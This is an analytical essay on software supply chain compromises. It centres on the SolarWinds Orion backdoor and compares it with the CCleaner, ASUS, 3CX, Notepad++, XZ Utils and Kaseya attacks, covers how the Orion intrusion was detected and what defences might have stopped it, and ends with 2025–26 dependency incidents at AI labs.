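The five days between FireEye's announcement of its own breach and its disclosure of the Orion backdoor offer a possible test of whether only the need for secrecy held the operators back. If so, they then had a reason to exploit as many of the remaining backdoors as they could, as the Exchange hackers later did with vulnerable servers. The public DNS records contain no selections after September. This may be a sign of restraint, but the records have large gaps, and the operators may not have known that FireEye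 had traced the breach to Orion. A small team that prepared its tools separately for each victim also could not have done much in five days.

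## Comparison with other compromises of trusted suppliers

The Orion operators infected thousands of organisations and pursued about a hundred. Other attackers have also reached many computers through a trusted vendor and then concentrated on a few, so this behaviour was not unique to one Russian team. But investigators counted different things in each case and probably found only some of the operations.

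Four compromises of widely used software are similar enough to the Orion compromise to compare. They involved CCleaner, which deletes unneeded files from Windows computers; ASUS Live Update, which installs new drivers and other software on ASUS computers; 3CX's internet telephone application for businesses; and Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers. The table also includes XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool, and Kaseya, whose software helps IT companies manage their clients' computers.

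| Operation | Exposed | Selected | How the attackers selected | Likely sponsor | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, 2020 | Up to 18,000 organisations | Fewer than 100 organisations, by SolarWinds' estimate | Using data that the backdoor sent back | Russia (SVR) | Almost 9 months |
| CCleaner, 2017 | 2.27 million computers | 40 computers | Comparing network names with a list on the attackers' server | Probably a Chinese group | About 4 weeks |
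| ASUS, 2018 | Possibly over 1 million computers | More than 600 hardware addresses | A list inside the malware | Possibly BARIUM, a group linked to China | About 7 months |
| 3CX, 2023 | Some of 600,000 customers | Fewer than 10 computers seen by Kaspersky | Unknown | North Korea | About 4 months |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Unknown | About a dozen computers seen by Kaspersky | Redirecting certain users' update requests | Probably China | About 6 months |
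| XZ Utils, 2024 | Users of some test and fast-moving versions of Linux | None known | No known selection | Unknown | About 5 weeks |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Up to about 1,500 businesses | No known selection | Not applicable | Criminals (REvil) | Hours |

The times start from the first delivery of tainted software, except for 3CX, where they start from the campaign's first known activity in November 2022.

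The CCleaner compromise reached more than 100 times as many computers as the Orion compromise reached organisations, yet the attackers selected only 40 computers. Avast, which owned CCleaner's maker, calculated that this was 0.0018% of installations and called the operation "a truly targeted attack". The percentage overstates how selective the attackers were, because most people who installed CCleaner were private individuals of no interest to a spy. The absolute numbers are more informative. In all five operations with a known selection stage, the attackers seem to have singled out between a handful and several hundred victims, regardless of how many they could have reached.

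### Four ways of choosing victims

CCleaner is the closest match to Orion. The attackers' malware reported each computer's name, network name, installed software and running programs. According to researchers at Cisco Talos, who analysed files from the attackers' server, a script checked each computer against lists of network names, internet addresses and computer names, and sent a second program only to those that matched. The lists included Cisco's own network. Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft* quotes Craig Williams of Talos, who called the first stage a "giant net" and said the attackers wanted only a tiny fraction of what it caught.

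The server's records also included government and bank computers, but the attackers passed over these. All 40 computers that received the second program belonged to technology and telecommunications companies. This is better evidence of deliberate choice than anything in the public Orion records, because the lists showing what the attackers were looking for survived.

The attackers also revised the lists during the operation. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) reports that the two companies with the most affected computers were missing from the list when investigators obtained it, apparently because the attackers had removed them after delivering the second program. Judging from the logs, the attackers were also studying which other companies had affected computers, including internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars,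 some of which Avast thought could have led to further supply chain attacks. Avast concluded that the operation was somebody's regular job because the operators connected to their main server 83 times, rarely on Saturdays and almost never on Sundays.

The ASUS attackers chose their targets before they released the tainted updater. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) dates the attack to between June and November 2018 and reports that more than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's security software had installed the updater. The malware hashed the hardware address of each network adapter and compared the hashes with a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded another program; otherwise, it wrote a small file containing dates a week ahead and stayed inactive.

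Kaspersky recovered 230 samples containing 14 lists of network adapter addresses, with between eight and 307 entries each. A few of the addresses were not unique. Every user of a certain version of VMware, a program for running simulated computers, had the same address on one virtual adapter. For these targets, the attackers also required the address of the computer's real network card to match. The Orion operators selected targets much less exactly, and may have chosen a window manufacturer because of its name.

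Hardware addresses do not normally travel beyond a local network, so the ASUS attackers must have obtained them beforehand. A reader commenting on *More Attacks against Computer Automatic Update Systems* (Schneier, 2019) wondered about the earlier campaign needed to gather them. If there was one, the attackers used the tainted updater to get back to people they had already identified. Kaspersky did not know who the targets were, so the purpose of the operation remains uncertain.

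The attackers who compromised 3CX got in through another vendor's software. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* traces the intrusion to an employee who in 2022 installed X_TRADER, a financial trading program, on a personal computer. The copy came from the program maker's website but already contained malware. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes how the attackers then compromised the systems that built 3CX's Windows and Mac applications. The infected application stayed dormant for one to four weeks before contacting the attackers, a delay similar to SUNBURST's.

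It then downloaded a program that stole system information and browser history. This seemed to be the whole attack until Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (2023) found that the attackers had also installed Gopuram, a full backdoor, on fewer than ten computers, and that they were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. Nobody has reported how they chose those computers, but the browser history would have helped them identify who worked with cryptocurrency.

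The attackers in the 3CX case probably chose their victims in order to steal from them. Kaspersky attributed the campaign with medium to high confidence to Lazarus, a North Korean group known for stealing cryptocurrency, and 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response* reports Mandiant's high confidence in a North Korean connection. Thieves who want to steal from a few cryptocurrency wallets have as much reason as spies to avoid other victims. The small number of victims in the Orion case is therefore weak evidence of espionage without the evidence of what the operators took.

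The Notepad++ attackers went further by delivering malware to very few users. They compromised the company that hosted the program's website, not the program itself. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces a statement by the developer, Don Ho, who said the attackers had redirected update requests from certain users to their own servers. Older versions of the updater did not properly check that a download was genuine. The hosting company found that the attackers had searched specifically for the Notepad++ domain and had shown no interest in other customers on the same server.

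Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identified about a dozen targeted machines. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT service provider in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group, mainly because one of the campaign's loaders closely resembled one from the group's earlier work.

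Each method has a drawback for the attackers. Anyone who captures a copy of malware that contains a target list can identify the targets, as Kaspersky showed by cracking all the hashed ASUS addresses. A list on a server stays secret until investigators obtain the server. Choosing victims before delivery leaves the fewest copies to find, but the attackers have to recognise a target from its update request alone. SUNBURST needed no list or advance knowledge, but it left a backdoor on thousands of networks where someone might have noticed it.

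### How independent and complete the cases are

The CCleaner and ASUS attacks may not be independent examples. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) reports that investigators found ShadowPad, a hacking tool associated with a Chinese group called Axiom, on four computers at CCleaner's maker. Kaspersky linked the ASUS attack to the group behind a 2017 incident in which attackers had hidden ShadowPad in another company's software. If the same people or close colleagues carried out both attacks, the selective targeting in both is evidence about only one team. The attribution of the CCleaner attack is also uncertain. Avast warned that the Chinese clues would have been easy to forge, and the operators' working hours suggested a time zone well to the west of China.

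Even so, the cases include operations attributed to Russia, China and North Korea, and the attackers narrowed down their victims in quite different ways. They are unlikely to have all been copying one another.

The counts of selected victims are less certain than they look in the table. The figures for 3CX and Notepad++ include only computers running Kaspersky's products. In the ASUS case, Kaspersky saw 57,000 affected users and estimated that the total might exceed a million, or about 18 times as many. At the same ratio, the fewer than ten Gopuram victims would become up to about 170, and the dozen Notepad++ victims about 210. The ratio could easily be wrong for particular countries. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, so the company was poorly placed to see American victims the following year. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack* reports that Palo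 Alto Networks later found affected organisations in the United States and Europe, including software developers and cloud hosting companies.

Estimates of how many computers received the second program in the CCleaner compromise changed greatly during the investigation. Early reports suggested that no computer had run it. Talos then found 20 recipients in about four days of records. SecurityWeek reported Avast's view that the true total might be in the hundreds, since the logs covered so little of the operation. Investigators later found a backup of the missing records, which the attackers had copied to another server after their database crashed. The total came to 40, which meant Avast's estimate had been several times too high, although 40 hours of records are still missing.

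Some of the numbers may also be small because defenders interrupted the attackers. Security companies exposed the 3CX compromise in late March 2023, and Kaspersky had seen Gopuram infections rise only that month. The CCleaner attackers had less than four weeks and were still looking for new targets. The Orion, ASUS and Notepad++ operations each lasted months, so interruption does less to explain why they were narrow.

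### XZ Utils and patience

The XZ Utils compromise shows an attacker's patience more clearly than any of these cases. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes to the project, which a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained largely alone. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases and added a backdoor to the versions released in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it at the end of March while investigating why remote logins on his test machines had become about half a second slower.

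Whoever was behind the name did more than two years of genuine work before getting anything in return, which required far more effort than SUNBURST's timer did. Preparing the Orion compromise took about 14 months, from the earliest confirmed access to the first tainted update for customers.

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) compares the Orion and XZ Utils operations using 61 published reports. It classes Orion as an attack on build systems and XZ Utils as an attack on people, and identifies 316 separate attacker actions in the Orion case and 168 in the XZ Utils case. Both sets of attackers abused trusted relationships and disguised their data. But we can infer little about whom the XZ Utils attackers wanted to reach from their choice of software, because many versions of Linux include it and the tainted releases had not spread beyond test and fast-moving versions when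 Freund reported the compromise.

The backdoor accepted commands only from someone with a particular cryptographic key. Its owners could therefore have kept other hackers out and chosen which machines to enter, which would have suited a selective operation, but they could equally have entered every machine they found. No one has identified a victim or established who Jia Tan was, so the case shows that some attacker was willing to wait for years, but not that the attacker was an intelligence service.

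Attackers can also be selective without long preparation. The Notepad++ attackers were inside the hosting company by June 2025, and Kaspersky saw their first malicious update in late July. They showed some patience later, changing their tools about once a month to keep the operation going and holding on to stolen credentials for three months after losing access to the server. The CCleaner attackers fall in between, as they had a preliminary version of their second program on the vendor's computers five months before the tainted release. Patience and selectivity often go together in these cases, but one is not a reliable sign of the other.

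### Kaseya and the attraction of a wide attack

On 2 July 2021 the criminal group REvil used a previously unknown flaw in Kaseya's VSA software to attack the IT companies that ran it. REvil used the companies' servers to send their clients a fake update that encrypted the clients' files. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers and up to about 1,500 businesses that those customers served. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working. REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock every victim's files.

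REvil and the Orion operators both exploited management products that customers had given wide access to their computers. But an extortionist has to announce the attack to get paid, so secrecy is worthless once the encryption starts. Each extra victim may bring in money and requires little extra work. A supermarket with no secrets is as good a target as a ministry, and perhaps a better one, because it loses money every hour it stays closed.

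The attacker's purpose therefore predicts the breadth of an attack better than the attacker's nationality or skill. State hackers have also used a vendor's updates to spread damage when that was their aim, as Russia's military intelligence service did with NotPetya in 2017. An organisation that learns of a compromised supplier cannot know at first which kind of attacker it faces. If the attack follows the Orion pattern, most customers are probably safe from further intrusion, but if it follows the Kaseya pattern, all of them are probably in immediate danger.

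### What the SVR did next

The SVR's later operations suggest that it remained interested in technology suppliers but usually got in by simpler means than the Orion compromise.

Microsoft reported in October 2021 that the group had targeted more than 140 cloud resellers and technology service providers since May, and had compromised as many as 14. Resellers often hold administrative rights over their customers' accounts, and the hackers hoped to use those rights to enter the customers' systems. The campaign tried to exploit trust in vendors, as did the earlier attempt to reach CrowdStrike through a reseller. But the hackers broke into the resellers with deceptive emails and password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), which require far less engineering than SUNSPOT did.

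In December 2023, American, British and Polish agencies announced that the SVR had been exploiting a flaw in TeamCity servers since September, after TeamCity's maker, JetBrains, had released a fix. Software developers use TeamCity to build and test their products, and the SVR had exploited the same kind of machine at SolarWinds. An intruder on such a server might be able to tamper with software before its maker signs it, but the agencies had not seen the SVR use its access in that way.

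The TeamCity victims do not fit the idea of careful selection well. They included makers of billing software, medical devices and video games, and the agencies thought the SVR had broken in opportunistically, exploiting servers that their owners had not updated. The service may have intended to sort through the victims later, as it did with Orion's customers. It may also have wanted access to a range of software companies in case one proved useful. The agencies interrupted the operation too early to tell.

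Microsoft says the theft of its corporate email began in late November 2023, when the hackers used password spraying to guess the password of an old test account that lacked a second login check. They then used the permissions of an old test application to reach employees' mailboxes. They read the email of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal departments, and at first looked for what Microsoft knew about their group. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024. In March it added that they had used information from the emails to try to gain further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the stolen messages contained passwords or keys that customers had sent to Microsoft.

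In this operation, the hackers were selective about which mailboxes they read, and they treated Microsoft as both a target and a possible route to its customers. They got in by guessing a password and did not need to subvert a vendor. An intelligence service that can reach the email of Microsoft's leadership this way needs a good reason to spend a year on a supplier's build system.

In August 2025 Amazon announced that it had disrupted an SVR campaign in which hackers added code to legitimate websites. The code sent about 10% of visitors to fake security checks, where the hackers tried to persuade them to approve the hackers' device for access to their Microsoft accounts. The visitors trusted the websites, but the websites were not suppliers with access to the visitors' systems. Redirecting only a tenth of visitors made the code harder to notice, but it did not select people by identity.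 Amazon saw the campaign as an attempt to reach more people.

The 2026 reporting is consistent with this. ThreatRoundup's headline for its summary of a vendor's December profile was that the group had stopped breaking in and started asking for logins. Such a profile mostly reflects the incidents visible to the vendor, and it could not include a supplier compromise that nobody had yet discovered. Still, no one has so far publicly tied the SVR to another operation like Orion, in which it altered a vendor's product and shipped it to thousands of customers.

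### The operations nobody found

The known cases are a poor sample of all supplier compromises because attacks that reach few computers are less likely to be discovered. Suppose each computer that receives tainted software has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading someone to discover the attack. The chance of discovery would then be about 0.1% for an attack on a dozen computers, about 83% for one on 18,000, and nearly 100% for one on a million.

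The invented figure is too low for computers on which attackers work by hand, because their activity gives defenders more to notice. If the chance of discovery were 5% for each victim, the attack on a dozen victims would have a 46% chance of being discovered. The number of undiscovered narrow operations could therefore be large or modest, depending on a detection rate that no one has measured.

The Notepad++ case shows how such an operation can escape attention. Nearly all users received genuine updates, so security companies had nothing to find in those users' copies. According to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, the first public warning came in early December 2025 from Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had heard of incidents at three organisations. Two months later, Kaspersky (2026) announced that two of the three toolsets it had found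 were still unknown to the public. An organisation that had searched only for the published traces could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

Even a wide attack can go unrecognised if the malware does nothing on most machines. In June 2018 an ASUS owner posted a picture of a suspicious update message on Reddit, and other users looked into it. Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019. The users had apparently seen signs of it, but they had no visible harm to report.

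Investigators may also find an operation but miss its selective part. Someone who read only the early reports on CCleaner and 3CX would have classed both as broad attacks, because the later stages reached so few computers. Packet Storm's *Another Supply Chain Attack Discovered During 3CX Investigation* quotes Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, who expected more 3CX victims to come forward because some organisations did not yet know they had been compromised. Other attacks that look indiscriminate may have had a second stage that nobody recovered.

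This suggests that selective operations are more common than the public record implies, but not that they make up a large share of supplier compromises. Hamer and colleagues cite counts of malicious open-source packages that rose from 929 in 2020 to 459,070 in 2024, and most such packages come from attackers who do not choose their victims. The famous cases are also well known partly because they were sophisticated or affected many organisations, as Hamer and colleagues noted of the three they studied. Comparing famous cases can show that several states have used vendors selectively, but not how likely it is that the next vendor compromise will be selective state espionage.

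## What detected or blocked the intrusion

At least four organisations noticed signs of the attackers in 2020, but only the last of them, FireEye, traced the activity to a compromised Orion update. At some other organisations, a firewall stopped the backdoor from contacting the attackers. These cases give some evidence about which defences worked, but the comparison is poorly controlled because organisations with strict firewalls or expert staff probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

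### Three sightings before the discovery

The Justice Department was the first to notice unusual traffic. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired report that in late May 2020 the department saw a server running a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department asked Mandiant whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft. The investigators suspected a direct break-in, possibly through a flaw in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find a flaw. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July without solving the mystery, and the department bought Orion a month later.

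The department later estimated that the attackers first reached its email on 7 May. If so, the department noticed a problem within about three weeks, but the attackers kept their access for another seven months.

The second detection was at an American think tank that had hired Volexity. According to Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank*, the intruders had already broken in twice. The first time, they used several backdoors and remained undetected for years. After Volexity removed them, they returned through a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software and, as SecurityWeek reported, got around the think tank's second login check. They broke in a third time, through Orion, in June and July 2020.

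Volexity concluded that the Orion server was the likely source but did not understand how the intruders had used it. In a statement that a reader posted under Schneier's article, the company said that someone had restarted the machines several times before its investigators arrived, which erased evidence in memory. Volexity's founder, Steven Adair, told NPR that his team had suspected a bad update. They secured the client's systems but did not contact SolarWinds or the government, because "we thought we didn't have enough evidence to reach out". He was speaking after the discovery, and the company's earlier statement was less definite about an update.

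The think tank is also unusually good evidence of selection. Volexity found that the intruders mainly wanted the email of specific people and had pursued it before they had access through Orion. If Volexity was right that the same group carried out all three intrusions, the operators were already targeting this victim when Orion gave them another way in.

Palo Alto Networks made the third known detection when its software blocked an attempt to install Cobalt Strike. NPR dates this to about three months after Volexity's case, or roughly October. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told NPR that the two companies then investigated together for three months and closed the inquiry without identifying a supply chain attack. At least one of these timings must be wrong, because three months from October would run past FireEye's discovery. The block protected Palo Alto Networks but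 not SolarWinds' other customers.

### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye's investigation began in late November 2020 with a security alert. Mandia (2021) told two House committees, in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone goes on sale, but a member of FireEye's security team called the employee, who had not registered the phone.

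FireEye, whose business is investigating break-ins, assigned about 100 people to the investigation and already had tools keeping detailed records of activity on its network. The investigators still ran out of leads before they knew how the intruders had got in. The earliest sign of compromise was on an Orion server, so they decompiled the whole product, turning the finished program back into readable code, and found the backdoor. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee at its *Open Hearing* (2021) that there was "no magic wand" for finding the next one.

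Mandiant was part of FireEye, so the company that later found the backdoor had already examined the Justice Department's Orion server months earlier and missed it. Its task there may have been much narrower, perhaps limited to a single trial server. At FireEye, it was investigating the theft of its own tools, with far more staff and better records than most clients could offer. Few organisations would have taken apart a supplier's entire product because of one suspicious server.

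At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Mark Warner asked whether the country would "still be in the dark" if FireEye had not found the intruders and come forward. The operation might well have lasted longer, but three others had already noticed signs of it, and another victim might have worked out what was happening.

### Why nobody connected the sightings

SolarWinds was in the best position to connect the sightings, because both the Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks had contacted it. But the department's investigators had asked about a flaw in Orion, whereas SUNBURST was malicious code added to the program. SolarWinds' engineers could not have found SUNBURST in their stored source code, because SUNSPOT had changed only the copy used in the build.

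Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity also discourages companies from reporting break-ins. Mandia proposed a confidential system modelled on the one that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report safety incidents without punishment. Warner suggested mandatory reporting and perhaps an investigating body like the one for transport accidents. Such schemes might have led Volexity to report its suspicion, but someone would still have had to recognise its importance. The government already knew of the Justice Department's sighting and had not found the backdoor from it.

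The government's own sensors missed the intrusion. CISA (2021) explained why in a letter to Senator Wyden. Its EINSTEIN system checked traffic entering and leaving civilian agencies' networks, mainly for known signs of attack, and nobody had yet identified any for SUNBURST. CISA also used machine learning to look for suspicious traffic, but neither this nor similar commercial tools detected the backdoor. Once investigators knew what to look for, CISA used EINSTEIN's traffic records to find agencies that might have been compromised.

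The operators' selectivity made it harder to connect the sightings. They used different files and internet addresses for different victims, so details from the Justice Department's server might not have matched anything at the think tank. Every working backdoor contacted avsvmcloud.com, but a defender had to find that name among a network's many ordinary DNS queries and realise that other organisations should search for it.

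The operators' selectivity also kept the number of sightings low. All four organisations appear to have been among the hundred or so that the operators singled out, and no similar sighting is known from the thousands where the backdoor stayed dormant. Seven months of manual work in 100 organisations is at most 700 organisation-months. Four sightings in that time give a monthly rate of at least 0.6% per organisation, and the single discovery of the backdoor gives at least 0.14%. Both rates are rough, especially the second, which rests on one discovery by an exceptionally capable victim.

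At the same rates, 1,000 exploited organisations would have produced about 40 sightings. Half of the known sightings reached SolarWinds, so the company might have heard of about 20. It could treat two unexplained incidents as separate problems, but 20 would have been much harder to dismiss. This shows the operators benefited from having few victims, but not that they limited the number for this reason.

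### Blocking outbound connections

SolarWinds stated in May 2021 that customers who had installed a tainted update only on servers without internet access could not have been affected, because the SUNBURST backdoor could not contact the attackers.

When Senator Wyden asked, CISA agreed that firewalls could have protected agencies from the backdoor if they had blocked all outgoing traffic. CISA had seen networks where such firewalls blocked the backdoor's connection attempts and no further exploitation followed. The blocked attempts are stronger evidence than the lack of further exploitation, because the operators left most infected networks alone anyway.

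CISA cautioned that the measure would not stop every type of intrusion and that some agencies might be unable to adopt it because of how they operate. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US technical standards, already advised organisations to allow only the traffic they needed. CISA agreed but considered it impractical to impose specific settings on agencies with different needs.

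Blocking Orion servers' internet connections would probably have caused little disruption. Ramakrishna told Wyden's office that the servers did not need to contact unknown machines on the internet, and that even their connection to solarwinds.com provided only limited functions. He had an interest in pointing out what customers could have done, but the claim is plausible for a product that monitors an organisation's internal network. A customer could also have allowed connections to SolarWinds and blocked all others.

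A firewall that blocks a server's web traffic may still let some of its DNS queries out, because the organisation's own DNS server may forward them to the internet. SUNBURST could then have identified its victim to the operators, but the firewall would have blocked the web connection it needed to receive detailed commands. The operators may therefore have been unable to reach some networks that appear in the passive DNS records, possibly including a few they had selected.

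SC Magazine reported that security experts did not think blocking outbound traffic would have been enough to keep the attackers out. The think tank's intruders had found two other ways in before they used Orion, which supports that view. Close to 30% of the known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. A strict firewall probably gave the most complete protection to organisations that the operators did not want enough to try another route.

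### Checking the build itself

Source review and code signing both failed to catch SUNBURST because SUNSPOT swapped a source file during the build, after review and before signing. A signature only protects a program from changes made after it is signed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told NPR that the attackers knew companies tend to check their code before a build, and so made the swap at the last possible moment.

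SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. A tampered build would not match the other two, so attackers would have to make the same change in all three to escape notice. This works only if the environments are truly separate. The Orion attackers had used stolen credentials inside SolarWinds for at least nine months before their first test, which might be long enough to find a way into all three.

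The comparison is difficult because two untampered builds of the same source code often differ. A build tool may record the time or a folder name in the finished file, for example. Developers who want reproducible builds remove such differences, so that the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Anyone with the source code can then rebuild the program and compare the result with the maker's version. This suits open-source software best. Orion's customers did not have its source code, so SolarWinds would have had to do the check itself or hire an outside auditor.

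A third remedy is a signed record of how a program was built, including the source code, tools and machine used. Customers can then refuse a program if its record is missing or lists an unapproved machine. But a record that listed only the official version of Orion's source code would have looked correct, because SUNSPOT swapped a source file after the build had started. To catch the swap, a system beyond the attackers' control would have to check the files that the build tool actually used.

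None of these remedies would reliably catch malicious code that is already in the official source. In the XZ Utils case, Jia Tan hid the backdoor in the project's test files and included a build file that activated it. Several independent machines could have built that release and produced identical programs, all containing the backdoor.

### Ranking the safeguards

Hamer and colleagues studied the Orion and XZ Utils compromises and the Log4j case to work out which safeguards organisations should adopt first. Log4j is a widely used logging program in which a volunteer had accidentally introduced a serious flaw. They matched the attackers' actions described in 106 reports to MITRE's catalogue of 203 attack techniques, and found 114 of the techniques in at least one case and 94 in the Orion case.

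The researchers then matched each technique with the safeguards that counter it, using 73 safeguards from ten published security frameworks. They used four matching methods: following links between existing frameworks, asking the language model GPT-4o mini, adapting MITRE's recommendations and collecting advice from the reports. GPT-4o mini had agreed with the researchers on 82% of a sample of 150 technique-safeguard pairs. They kept the 235 pairs on which at least three methods agreed.

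Each safeguard's score was the number of techniques it countered multiplied by the number of cases in which it helped. Role-based access control, which gives people only the access their jobs require, scored highest at 90. System monitoring scored 87, and boundary protection, which includes firewalls, scored 75. The next highest, monitoring changes to configuration settings, scored only 33. Most of the top ten are ordinary security measures that would also help against attacks not involving suppliers.

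The team also found three safeguards missing from all ten frameworks, so an organisation that followed every framework would still have had gaps. The missing safeguards were support for the open-source projects that organisations depend on; automated scanning for unusual behaviour in the environments where software is developed, built and used; and partnerships for sharing information during a response. Such partnerships might have helped the Orion investigators, who each had only part of the evidence.

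The ranking is a poor guide to what would have stopped the Orion compromise, because it counts every technique equally. Many of the 94 techniques came after the operators had entered a customer's network. A safeguard that makes 30 of these harder outranks one that would have stopped SUNSPOT, even though there would have been no tainted update without SUNSPOT. This helps explain the low score of SLSA, a framework focused on build integrity. It contains only 8% of the safeguards relevant to the Orion case, compared with 68% for NIST's broader supply chain guidance. The study did not measure how well any safeguard works in practice and left that to future research.

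### What customers could have known

Customers could not inspect SolarWinds' build servers, but they could read the company's public statements about its security. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in a case that centred on whether those statements were honest. In July 2024 the court dismissed much of the case but allowed the SEC to pursue fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website.

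The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle. On 20 November they instead asked for a dismissal with prejudice, which bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* attributes the decision to the agency's discretion. According to the SEC's announcement, the agency added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the filing does not explain what had changed since July.

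SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* reports that SolarWinds called the dismissal a "vindication". The dismissal ended the company's legal risk from the case, but no court decided whether the security statement was false, so it is still unsettled whether SolarWinds misled people who relied on it.

An exposed password was another warning sign. Security researcher Vinoth Kumar told NPR that he had found "solarwinds123", the password to a server holding SolarWinds software, on a public message board. Brown replied that an intern had shared the password, that it belonged to a file-transfer site, and that it had nothing to do with the compromise. A customer who knew about the leak might reasonably have doubted the company's security habits, but could not have inferred that someone had tampered with Orion.

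The Justice Department had investigated its own suspicious Orion server, so it knew much more than an ordinary customer, yet it still bought the product. Even a candid security statement could not have disclosed an intrusion that SolarWinds had not discovered, but it might have persuaded cautious customers to restrict their Orion servers' internet access. That would have blocked SUNBURST even if they never learned it was there.

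## Vendor and dependency compromises at AI labs in 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI labs buy software and services too, and they can't inspect their suppliers' systems much better than Orion's customers could inspect SolarWinds'. They also rely on dependencies, meaning outside software that a product or organisation needs to work. Many are free open-source packages that developers' tools download automatically. Between November 2025 and November 2026, intruders compromised a series of suppliers and packages connected with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

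The table lists the incidents with the closest connection to a lab or its customers.

| Incident | What the supplier or software could reach | What the intruders took | Duration | Who is blamed | Were victims selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Data on visitors to OpenAI's developer website | Names, email addresses, rough locations and account IDs | Unknown | Nobody named | Unknown |
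| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Computers that installed it, including Mercor's | Mercor's company and contractor data | About 40 minutes | TeamPCP, a hacking group | Not by the tainted package; unclear at Mercor |
| Axios library, March 2026 | OpenAI's process for signing Mac applications | Probably nothing from OpenAI | About 3 hours | A North Korean group | No sign of it |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Two OpenAI employees' computers | Some credentials | Not stated | Nobody named | No sign of it |
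| OpenCode Console, October 2026 | Customers' keys for AI services | Possibly those keys | Reported as one night | Nobody named | Only users with stored keys |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Computers that installed it | Cloud credentials | About 2 hours | Nobody named | No sign of it |
| Anthropic's business software, October 2026 | Sales, personnel and IT data | Meeting transcripts, pay details and messages | Under 12 hours to get in | Cathedral, a security startup | Yes |
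| WorkOS, October 2026 | Customers' login services and contact records | Contact and support records | 5 days | A researcher's AI agent | No |
| Northflank, October 2026 | Customers' passwords and keys | Probably those keys | Unknown | Nobody named | Unknown |

For the tainted packages, the duration is the time they were available to download.

### Intrusions that reached a lab's own systems

Axios is a widely used JavaScript library that lets programs exchange data over the web. On 31 March 2026, hackers took over a developer's account and published two infected versions of the library. CPO Magazine reports that the versions were available for three hours and installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer.

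According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job that the company used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the infected versions of Axios. The job had access to the certificate that identifies four programs, including the ChatGPT desktop application, as OpenAI's. It also had access to the material needed for notarization, Apple's separate check on Mac software.

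The malware was therefore running very close to the system OpenAI used to sign its products. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), by a news outlet unrelated to the library of the same name, explains that hackers with access to the signing system could have made fake OpenAI applications that computers would accept as genuine. They would still have had to persuade people to install the fakes, whereas the Orion operators altered the real product and SolarWinds delivered it for them.

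OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, based on when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their applications by 8 May. It also reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate and found no unexpected ones.

OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The job accepted whatever code a movable label pointed to instead of one fixed version, and it had no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have blocked a package that was available for three hours, but not SUNBURST, which went undetected for almost nine months.

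Six weeks later malware got into OpenAI again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a tainted version of TanStack, another open-source library, infected two employees' computers. OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum package age after the Axios incident, but the two computers did not yet have the new settings. The tainted package was part of a wider attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud.

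This time the malware copied what OpenAI called "limited credential material" from some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's products on Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android, so the company replaced all the certificates. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials, gained further access or taken other information.

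The TanStack incident is the clearest confirmed theft from an AI lab through a dependency. The malware had access to OpenAI's private source code, but according to OpenAI it took passwords or keys and no code, much as it would have at any other company. An intelligence service that had planned to get into OpenAI would probably have wanted to explore the company's systems.

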